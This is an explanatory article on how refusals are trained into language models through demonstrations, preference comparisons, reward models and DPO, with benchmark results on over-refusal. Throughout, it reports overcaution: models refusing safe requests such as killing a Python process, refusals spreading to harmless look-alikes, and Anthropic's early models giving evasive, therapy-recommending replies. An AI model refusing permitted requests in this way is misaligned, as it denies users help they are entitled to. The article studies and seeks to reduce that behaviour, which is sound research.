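# Demonstrations, preference data and reward models for training refusals: what each teaches and what it costs

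## Refusals, over-refusals and the labels used to train them

Refusal training teaches a language model which requests to decline and how to decline them. Without safeguards, an AI assistant will readily help with theft, violence or fraud. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore train their models further, using people's judgements about which answers are good or bad. The people who make these judgements are called labellers, and they are usually contractors or the developer's own researchers.

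The model should decline unsafe requests, answer safe ones that merely resemble them, and use a tone that fits the person asking. The standard for all three is the developer's written policy, which defines which requests are unsafe and how to respond to each kind.

### Types of refusal

The terms here largely follow *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study that matches each kind of request to an ideal type of response. A hard refusal is a brief decline. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. A soft refusal declines with care suited to the situation. If a user writes that they have been very sad and asks about ways to hurt themselves, the model should acknowledge their feelings while withholding any method, and a curt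 refusal would be a bad answer even though it also withholds the method.

Over-refusal means declining a request that the written policy allows. For example, a programmer who writes "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program, and a model that lectures them about killing instead of answering has over-refused.

A boundary prompt is close to the line between what the model should answer and what it should decline. OpenAI's example is a small-shop owner who asks, "What are some popular shoplifting methods I should look out for?" The policy is to answer, even though a thief could use much of the same information. OpenAI accepts that risk and treats any such use as human misuse, to be handled under its usage policies, which allow it to act against an account.

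### The order of training

Most refusal training follows a sequence that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The sequence starts with a model pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of unlabeled internet text.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labellers write demonstrations, which are ideal responses to given prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them word by word. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

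For each of about 33,000 prompts, the labellers then ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from SFT models. Each ranking shows which response in every pair is better, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any single response a score.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. InstructGPT was trained this way on about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, with no new human labels. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the SFT version. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

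Human judgement also enters through the instructions that researchers give to labellers. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. As a result, the finished model followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The team wanted to add refusals later but foresaw two difficulties. Customers would probably need to configure what the model declines, because risks vary by application. Models trained to refuse also "could over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions", a concern the team raised before over-refusal had its own benchmark.

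### Four labels for one prompt

A labeller might have to judge two replies to the shopkeeper's question. Reply A lists common shoplifting methods but opens with a needless warning about misuse. Reply B is "I can't help with that." The table shows four ways to label the case, with illustrative scores.

| Label | The shopkeeper's question | What the label carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
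| Demonstration | The labeller writes a new reply: watch for goods hidden in bags, swapped price tags, and pairs who distract the staff | Full content, wording and tone | Which errors matter, and how much the wording could change before the reply went wrong |
| Comparison | A is better than B | Which of two actual replies to favour | The reason, the size of the gap, and whether even A is good enough |
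| Rating from 1 to 7 | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A rough level of quality for each reply | Which fault cost A its point |
| Yes/no answer about one rule | "Does the reply refuse?" A: no. B: yes | A definite fact about one feature | Everything outside that rule, including whether the advice is any good |

A rating can leave out much of what the labeller noticed. Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule for scoring replies to requests that call for a hard refusal. A short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, each undesirable trait lowers the score by one point, and disallowed content lowers it to 1. A reply that scores 5 therefore has two undesirable traits, such as being judgemental and long-winded, but the score doesn't identify them. A model trained on the score alone has to infer them from many other examples.

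A yes/no label records the reason for a judgement if the question is narrow. Ouyang and colleagues used to ask labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They switched to more specific questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

A yes/no label for whether a reply refuses also means little until someone has classified the prompt, because refusing is good when a thief is asking and bad when the shopkeeper is. Other labels have the same problem, though less obviously. Even a perfect demonstration of how to answer the shopkeeper doesn't show how to treat the thief. The training data shows which requests to refuse and which to answer only if it includes examples of both.

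### Preference models and reward models

Developers can use comparisons to train a preference model or a reward model. A preference model takes a prompt with two responses and predicts which one a labeller would choose, while a reward model takes a prompt with one response and returns a score. RL needs the score because the responses that the model produces during training have to be rated.

In practice one network often does both jobs. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two scores gives the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices. The team therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and chose the average score of the labellers' demonstrations. A positive score from such a model means that a response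 compares well with others, but doesn't show that it complies with the written policy.

Many papers use the terms "preference model" and "grader" loosely. Mu and colleagues call their method "preference modeling", but it outputs a score for a single response, and most of the judgements behind that score come from a grader, a language model that checks responses against written rules.

### Measuring safety and over-refusal

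Two shares summarise most results. One is the share of responses without disallowed content, which Mu and colleagues call Not-Unsafe. The other is the share of safe requests that the model does not refuse, which they call Not-Overrefuse. Writing S for the first and A for the second, the F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × S × A / (S + A)

F1, the harmonic mean of S and A, is low if either share is low. A model that refuses everything never produces disallowed content, so its S is 100%, but its A is 0% and its F1 is therefore zero.

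A model that refuses nothing can get a high F1 score. Its A is 100%, but its S depends on the test, because Not-Unsafe counts responses to all prompts, and harmless prompts seldom draw disallowed content from any model. Suppose the model writes disallowed content exactly when a prompt calls for a refusal. The automated evaluation by Mu and colleagues had 588 prompts to answer and 750 that called for a hard or soft refusal, so S would be 588/1,338, or 43.9%, and F1 would be 61.1%. Their human evaluation had 283 prompts to answer and 70 to refuse, which would raise S to 80.2% and F1 to 89.0%. Because the mix of prompts alone can change the same model's F1 by 28 points, F1 scores are comparable only between models tested on the same prompts.

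Computing each failure rate on its own class of prompts removes this problem. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines an over-refusal rate on benign prompts only and a harmful compliance rate on toxic prompts only. The model that refuses nothing then has a harmful compliance rate of 100% on any mix of prompts. None of these figures measures tone, which Mu and colleagues measure separately as the share of hard refusals in the ideal style.

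*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test suite devoted to over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, violence inside video games, and questions about history. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe prompts help identify models that score well on the safe ones by answering everything.

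The paper classifies responses by hand, separating full refusals from partial ones, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. It also refused every unsafe prompt, all but one of them fully. Mistral's 7B model fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Automatic counting ranked the models in the same order but made mistakes. For example, a search for stock phrases marked GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

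Those scores are now out of date. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly, and it introduces a larger and harder benchmark. A lightly restricted model wrote toxic prompts and then rewrote them into safe ones that still sounded alarming. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts labelled safe, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus 600 toxic prompts as a check. Machine labelling at this scale lets some errors through. The paper estimates that somewhat under 2% of the "safe" prompts are toxic, and refusing one of those is not an over-refusal.

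Benchmarks like these can test the common belief that making a model safer makes it less helpful. Across 32 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Across 21 models whose weights anyone can download, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The studies measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted every failure to refuse a toxic prompt against a model, even if its reply was harmless, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted only replies with unsafe content. A model that refuses readily would refuse more of both toxic and safe prompts, so the high correlation is weaker evidence of an unavoidable trade-off than it looks. Results for individual models in Al Hasan and Biswas's later audit also suggest the trade-off is avoidable. On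 OR-Bench prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B over-refused 0.8% of the time and complied harmfully 0.16% of the time. The rates for Airavata, an Indian model, were 40.7% and 11.7%.

### A fine-grained and moving target

Röttger and colleagues attribute most over-refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" and misses the sentence around it. They suspect that Llama 2's safety training mostly showed such words in dangerous contexts, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. The resulting behaviour was erratic. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but would not help a user beat their partner at checkers. Tiny changes to a prompt could make a model answer instead of refusing.

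Newer models still differ widely on prompts where one detail decides whether to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) groups protein-design requests in sets of three that keep the task the same and change only the target, for example from a human protein to one from tuberculosis bacteria to a regulated toxin. In May 2026, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 prompts. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate, so refusing more often did not mean judging better. Half of 18 frontier models also gave hedged, partial help on the riskiest prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses. The problem persists when the prompts are newly worded. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Claude 3.5 answered about 67% of benign prompts both on a fixed set and on newly generated ones, while GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth.

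The correct answer to a prompt can also change because developers revise their written policies. In February 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public policy for its models, referred to requests that require "refusal or extra caution" (OpenAI, 2025). By October, the same sentence read "refusal or safe completion" (*Model Spec*, 2025). The new wording reflected a change in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, so a partial answer without dangerous detail can score higher than a flat refusal. An older comparison that favoured the flat refusal may now be wrong.

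OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update in August 2026 that covered, among other things, how assistants should relate to teenagers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the policy up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour and that training may lag behind. Human labels also lag, because each one applies the policy as the labeller understood it that day. When the policy changes, the developer has to find and replace the affected labels.

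## Training on written example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations is the simplest way to teach refusals, and it takes little computation. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 demonstrations in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. A few hundred demonstrations can stop a model from answering most openly harmful requests. They work less well near the boundary between harmful and safe requests, where the model often starts refusing safe ones too.

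### How the training works

The developer first chooses the prompts. Harmful prompts often come from red-teaming records, which are conversations where people tried to get unsafe answers out of a model. The developer also includes a much larger number of ordinary requests, paired with ordinary answers, to keep the model useful for everything else.

Each prompt then needs an ideal response. Labellers can write it from scratch, as they did for InstructGPT, or edit a draft. In research papers, a stronger model usually writes the drafts. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, for example, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming records, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, and reviewed them by hand. Most of the responses were refusals.

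Training handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a demonstrated response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Training averages the loss over many demonstrations and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower that average. Many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

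The formula has no term for safety, so SFT makes "I'm sorry" more probable after some prompts in the same way that it makes a list of ingredients more probable after a request for a recipe.

### Why refusals spread

Models learn to refuse quickly, partly because refusals are so alike. Chen and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 7B using gradients, which give the direction and strength of the change each demonstration would make to the weights. For 200 refusals of harmful prompts, the top ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared size. For 200 helpful answers to ordinary prompts, the top ten accounted for 29%. Refusals therefore reinforce one another more than helpful answers do. When the team paired the same refusals with the ordinary prompts, the figure was 57%, so the repetitive wording explains much of the effect but not all.

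A model trained on example answers copies bad wording as readily as good. Bianchi and colleagues examined MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included many evasive replies to harmful questions. The model often replied that it did not understand the question instead of refusing, and replies like this were common in its training data.

A demonstration can't teach the model which errors matter, because SFT never marks any response as wrong. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the demonstrated words. Suppose the ideal answer to the shopkeeper begins "Watch for". For a given probability of those words, the loss is the same whether the model would otherwise have begun "Look out for", which is just as good, or "I can't", which is an over-refusal.

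Demonstrations also omit the reason for a refusal. If a demonstration refuses to explain how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, the model has to infer which part of the request was the problem. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn in this situation. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else, so the filing cabinet request became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. Before SFT, a version of Llama 3 with its restrictions removed refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in the loss reduced the refusal rate only to 71%. The model still refused 45% of more loosely reworded versions, which dropped several details of the original prompts.

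Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Training on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients. They measured this similarity between toxic prompts and safe look-alikes from XSTest and found that it stayed high throughout training, so SFT was teaching the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two groups apart. Even for a plainly harmless question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% partway through training.

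### How few demonstrations have an effect

When *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* appeared, many openly available models had no deliberate refusal training. Bianchi and colleagues started with 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of machine-written instructions and answers, and added 100 to 2,000 safety demonstrations. Their main tests used LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model. Two other models behaved similarly.

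The researchers manually checked 50 responses to malicious instructions from a model trained without safety demonstrations, and 44 were unsafe. Automatic harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 demonstrations. Adding 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the training set, reduced harm substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 demonstrations.

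The demonstrations also led to over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model responded to more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts with what the researchers called exaggerated safety. They suspected that the training set had too few prompts like those in XSTest.

Newer models show the same pattern. In 2026, Lu, Xu and colleagues repeated the method with 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted over 90% of toxic prompts but also rejected more than 20% of safe prompts that resembled toxic ones.

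Other researchers have tried to get the same safety from less data. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, used no safe responses to harmful prompts. They collected unsafe answers from the model itself, which are easy to obtain before safety training, and added a penalty that pushes the model's predicted words away from them. The penalty takes meaning into account, so it also discourages near-synonyms of the unsafe words. The table adds up their results on four test sets with 518 harmful prompts in total.

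| Safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones | LLaMA 7B, safe demonstrations | LLaMA 7B, penalised unsafe answers | LLaMA 13B, safe demonstrations | LLaMA 13B, penalised unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 harmful responses | 5 | 75 | 6 |
| 300 | 50 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 500 | 27 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

With 100 examples, penalising unsafe answers left less than a tenth as many harmful responses as imitating safe ones. With 1,000 examples, the gap was small in absolute terms. Writing the safe answers also required a stronger model, while the unsafe ones cost almost nothing to produce.

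However, the penalty did not reduce over-refusal. As training made the models safer, they also refused more of XSTest's safe prompts, and the trade-off was the same for both methods. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham conclude that refusals in the training data are not the cause of over-refusal. Their result shows that over-refusal can arise without any refusals to imitate, but not that refusal demonstrations are harmless, since Xue and colleagues produced severe over-refusal using only such demonstrations. In both experiments, the safety examples covered only harmful prompts. Neither experiment trained the model to answer safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, or marked needless refusals as wrong.

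### Safe boundary prompts as a counterweight

The most direct remedy is to add safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training set, each with a full answer. Xue and colleagues tested this by training the same unrestricted Llama 3 on refusals together with either about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples or 248 examples of this kind.

| Test | Before training | Refusals and 22,000 ordinary examples | Refusals and 248 harmless twins |
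|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts refused, hard subset of OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful prompts answered, Sorry-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The twins reduced over-refusal far more than a set of ordinary examples nearly ninety times as large, but they also moderately reduced safety. They had to be close matches to work this well. When the team replaced them with looser rewrites, refusals on a set of general user questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while harmful answers on Sorry-Bench fell to about 4%.

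These figures probably exaggerate the benefit a developer would see. A model that refuses nearly every maths problem is an unusually poor baseline, and Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing similar with about the same number of ordinary examples. The setup may have given the refusals too much weight. The team also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that makes mistakes. Even with the twins, the model refused the hard OR-Bench prompts more than three times as often as before training.

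Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama models on the same harmful prompts in the same order, with and without an equal number of safe prompts that looked like attempts to trick the model. Adding the safe prompts greatly reduced needless refusals but made the models slightly easier to trick. Both models still refused safe prompts of this kind more often than they had before the training.

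Boundary examples can also make a model less safe. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham generated 3,335 safe prompts containing words from their toxic prompts and had Mixtral, a model without safety training, answer them. Adding these examples, which outnumbered the 1,000 unsafe answers by more than three to one, made LLaMA 7B less safe. When the team raised the penalty on unsafe answers to compensate, the model started to produce text that was not English. The researchers blame the machine-written data, but Xue and colleagues also used machine-written prompts and had far better results with a small set matched closely to the harmful prompts. Both the closeness of the match and the proportion of boundary examples therefore seem to matter, although the two studies differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

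### The refusal margin

Counting refusals shows only what a model finally did. A more sensitive measure is the refusal margin, which compares the probabilities of two possible responses to the same prompt:

m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.012 to a refusal of the shopkeeper's question and 0.010 to a helpful answer. The margin is log(0.012/0.010), or 0.18, so the refusal is more likely. If training changes the probabilities to 0.011 and 0.012, the margin becomes −0.09 and the helpful answer becomes more likely. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, which tend to fall with length, so a fair comparison averages each response's log probability over its tokens. The small margins that Chen and colleagues report suggest that they did this.

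They applied ordinary SFT to three models that already had safety training, using 500 demonstrations written by GPT-4o: 200 refusals of harmful prompts, 200 answers to ordinary prompts and 100 answers to safe boundary prompts. On boundary prompts outside the training set, the models went, on average, from slightly favouring refusal to slightly favouring the helpful answer. The average margin fell from 0.187 to −0.086 in Gemma 7B, from 0.215 to −0.093 in Llama 2 7B, and from 0.159 to −0.081 in Llama 2 13B.

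Although the average is just below zero, many prompts are still above it. After SFT on 500 examples, Llama 2 7B complied with 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%. That is a large gain, but the model still refused about a third of these safe prompts, even though every label in its training data was correct.

The mathematics of the margin helps explain why. Each log probability is the negative of an SFT loss, so the margin equals the loss on the helpful answer minus the loss on the refusal. Write h for the average gradient from refusing harmful prompts. For one safe prompt, let r be the gradient that would teach the model to refuse it and a the gradient that would teach it to answer. A small training step of size η on the harmful prompts changes the safe prompt's margin by approximately

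Δm ≈ η h · (r − a)

The dot product measures how far two directions agree. The margin therefore rises whenever learning to refuse harmful prompts has more in common with learning to refuse the safe prompt than with learning to answer it. Chen and colleagues tested a condition that guarantees this for a small enough step. It held for 70% to 84% of safe boundary prompts outside the training set, depending on the model and the stage of training. For most of these prompts, the refusal demonstrations were pushing the model toward refusing, while the boundary demonstrations pushed it back toward answering. This mechanism is only part of the explanation, since the predicted changes correlated modestly with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37).

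One response is to give the harmful examples less weight. In Llama 2 7B, halving their weight raised compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts by under three percentage points, to 68.6%, but lowered the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 96% to 86%.

Chen and colleagues had more success by changing the training step. Their method takes each boundary example's gradient and removes the directions that dominate the refusals. It also adds a term that separates the model's internal representations of harmful and safe prompts. Three human judges compared responses to 200 safe boundary prompts without knowing which model had written them. Llama 2 7B needlessly refused 21.5% of the prompts after ordinary SFT and 10% with the new method. Both versions used the same 500 demonstrations, so ordinary SFT had not taught the model everything it could learn from them.

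### When a few hundred demonstrations suffice

A few hundred carefully written demonstrations are often enough to teach refusal to a model with little or no refusal training, if the harmful requests are direct and a standard refusal is the right response. The set should cover each kind of harm in the written policy and include similar but safe requests with full answers. Developers should also test the model on new harmful and safe prompts, because the training loss can keep falling while over-refusal gets worse.

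Harmful responses concentrated in one category are a sign that the set of demonstrations is too small or too narrow. In the experiment by Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, LLaMA 7B gave 80 harmful responses after training on 100 safe demonstrations, and 70 of them came from the 178 prompts about hate speech. It failed on ten of the other 340 prompts, or about 3%. The overall failure rate of 15% does not show this difference. It would make sense to add more demonstrations about hate speech next, while more about burglary would help little.

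Models trained on example answers can also be sensitive to how requests are phrased. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests written as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A developer who sees this pattern needs more varied prompts, since more questions of the same kind are unlikely to help.

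If a model's refusals of harmful prompts and of similar safe prompts rise together, more refusal demonstrations will probably make it worse. Examples close to the boundary between harmful and safe are the first thing to try, but their effect depends on the starting model. The 500 demonstrations that greatly helped Llama 2 lowered Gemma 7B's compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 62% to 58%, though they raised its compliance on XSTest from 70% to 81%. Qwen3 8B, a newer model, already complied with 84% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and reached only 86% after the same training. Developers working with a recent model may therefore see little improvement.

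Refusal counts also leave out poor answers. In the human evaluation of Llama 2 7B after ordinary SFT, the model refused 21.5% of safe requests. It answered another 12% but scored below four out of five for helpfulness, correctness or both. The remaining 66.5% of responses scored at least four on both measures.

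## Collecting comparisons and training on them directly

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison includes a response that the labeller rejected. If that response is a needless refusal, the model can learn directly to avoid it. Developers can train on comparisons through a separate reward model or, more simply, with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### How developers collect comparisons

The developer needs at least two responses to each prompt. They usually come from the model in training or one like it, so that the labels address mistakes the model makes. The responses must differ enough to give the labeller a real choice. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a public dataset for model safety, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) generated one response with default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the wording more varied. They then filtered out garbled text and kept good responses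 that had little in common.

The labeller's instructions define what "better" means. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks in which Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two possible responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The conversation continued from the chosen response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The initial dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

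Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

The team did only light quality checks. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the team vetted them by the quality of their conversations, not by whether their choices matched other people's. The researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. When they later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

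### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model links choices like these to scores. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a useful answer to the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods scores 1.5 and a flat refusal scores 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the answer 77% of the time. The prediction would be 50% if the scores were equal and 92% if the difference were 2.4.

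Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the labeller chose the answer and 1.46 if they chose the refusal, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

The formula assumes that one number captures everything the labeller cares about. If one response is both more helpful and more harmful than another, the model still has to combine helpfulness and harm into a single score.

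### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without fitting those scores first. For a prompt x with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)) − log(p(l | x) / p₀(l | x))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT version. Each ratio measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred response's ratio increases relative to the rejected one's. With a smaller constant β, this increase must be larger before the loss gets close to zero.

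At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 10. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.20.

The strength of each update is proportional to the probability that the current model gives to the wrong ordering, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.18 after the change above. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

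DPO needs no reward model because the language model's own probabilities can do the same job. In ordinary RL from human feedback, the developer maximises a reward r while penalising movement away from the starting model, with β as the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

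r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss.

DPO is simpler to run than RL because the model doesn't have to generate new responses during training. But this also means the model learns only from responses already in the dataset and gets no feedback on new mistakes it starts making as it changes.

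DPO can still match RL on safety. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used several methods to train LLaMA 7B on about 20,000 general and safety examples. DPO and RL with a reward model did best on a safety score that combined harmful answers, needless refusals and general harmlessness.

### Why both kinds of pair are needed

The DPO loss is directly related to the refusal margin m, the log probability of a refusal minus that of an answer. The starting model's margin is m₀.

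If a user asks how to get away with shoplifting, the labeller prefers a refusal to a list of tricks, so the expression in square brackets is m − m₀ and training raises the margin. If a shopkeeper asks which methods to look out for, the labeller prefers the list, so the expression is m₀ − m and training lowers the margin.

If a dataset contains only pairs like the thief's, nothing in it stops the higher margin from spreading to the shopkeeper's question, just as refusals spread in SFT. The shopkeeper's pair counters this by making the answer more probable and the refusal less probable. A demonstration directly increases only the answer's probability.

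The loss depends on how far the margin has moved, not on which response the model now favours. In the earlier example, the margin for the shopkeeper's question fell from 0.18 to −0.09, enough to reverse the model's preference. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.680, and training would keep moving the margin in the same direction. If the starting model strongly favours refusal on a prompt, the loss could become small while a refusal is still more likely.

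Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture learned to judge both.

Adding DPO after SFT can greatly reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, a model trained with SFT wrongly refused 40.5% of benign prompts. After DPO it refused 11% of them and still refused every harmful prompt. The paper credits DPO with widening the gap between a preferred refusal and a rejected unsafe answer. That explains why the model kept refusing harmful prompts, but not why it refused fewer benign ones, since such pairs push towards refusal. The paper also notes that DPO did not reward fluent Hausa, because the loss compares two responses without measuring the quality of either.

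The source of the preferred refusals matters too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that human-written refusals were very improbable under the SFT model. Training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Refusals that the model had written itself avoided both problems and cost nothing to write.

### What a comparison leaves unexplained

The main weakness of comparisons for fine-grained behaviour is that they don't record which difference decided the choice. A refusal of the thief's request is shorter and more apologetic than the list of tricks, and it contains no criminal advice. The labeller cares about the advice, but the label would be the same if they just liked short answers. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, however many ways the responses differ.

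DPO applies each preference label to the whole response. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so training raises the probability of the preferred response's apology along with that of its refusal. If both responses open with the same words, the contributions of those tokens cancel. Pairs that start alike and differ in only one respect would isolate the reason for a choice much better, but two independently sampled responses are rarely that similar.

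Training directly on comparisons can teach a model an unwanted tone. When a distressed user asks about ways to hurt themselves, a curt refusal is better than a response that describes a method. Training on that pair correctly favours the refusal, but it also makes the curt wording more probable. To teach a caring refusal, the developer needs another pair in which it is preferred to a curt one.

Labellers can also miss false information. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The preference models made a similar mistake on a test written by researchers. It included two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work, one admitting ignorance and the other giving a polished but subtly false explanation. The models scored the false one much higher.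 Bai and colleagues suggest that the researchers' polished text was unlike anything in the training data, which came only from language models.

### How Anthropic's data came to reward evasion

Early in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

Bai and colleagues trace this to the red-teaming task. Workers picked the more harmful of two responses, so training favoured the less harmful one. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to win such a comparison, and the model only has to recognise a harmful request to produce it. Being helpful is harder to learn. RL pushed the models' harmlessness scores to the top of the range found in the data, while their helpfulness could still improve.

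Continuing each conversation from the more harmful response made this worse, because after the first turn the data contained few good ways to handle a harmful request. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. The model could learn what to avoid from their comparisons, but not how to respond this way.

Using more helpfulness prompts during RL partly solved the problem. The researchers also planned to have workers choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst. In early trials, however, workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused when they had to pick the least harmful response, and made labelling errors.

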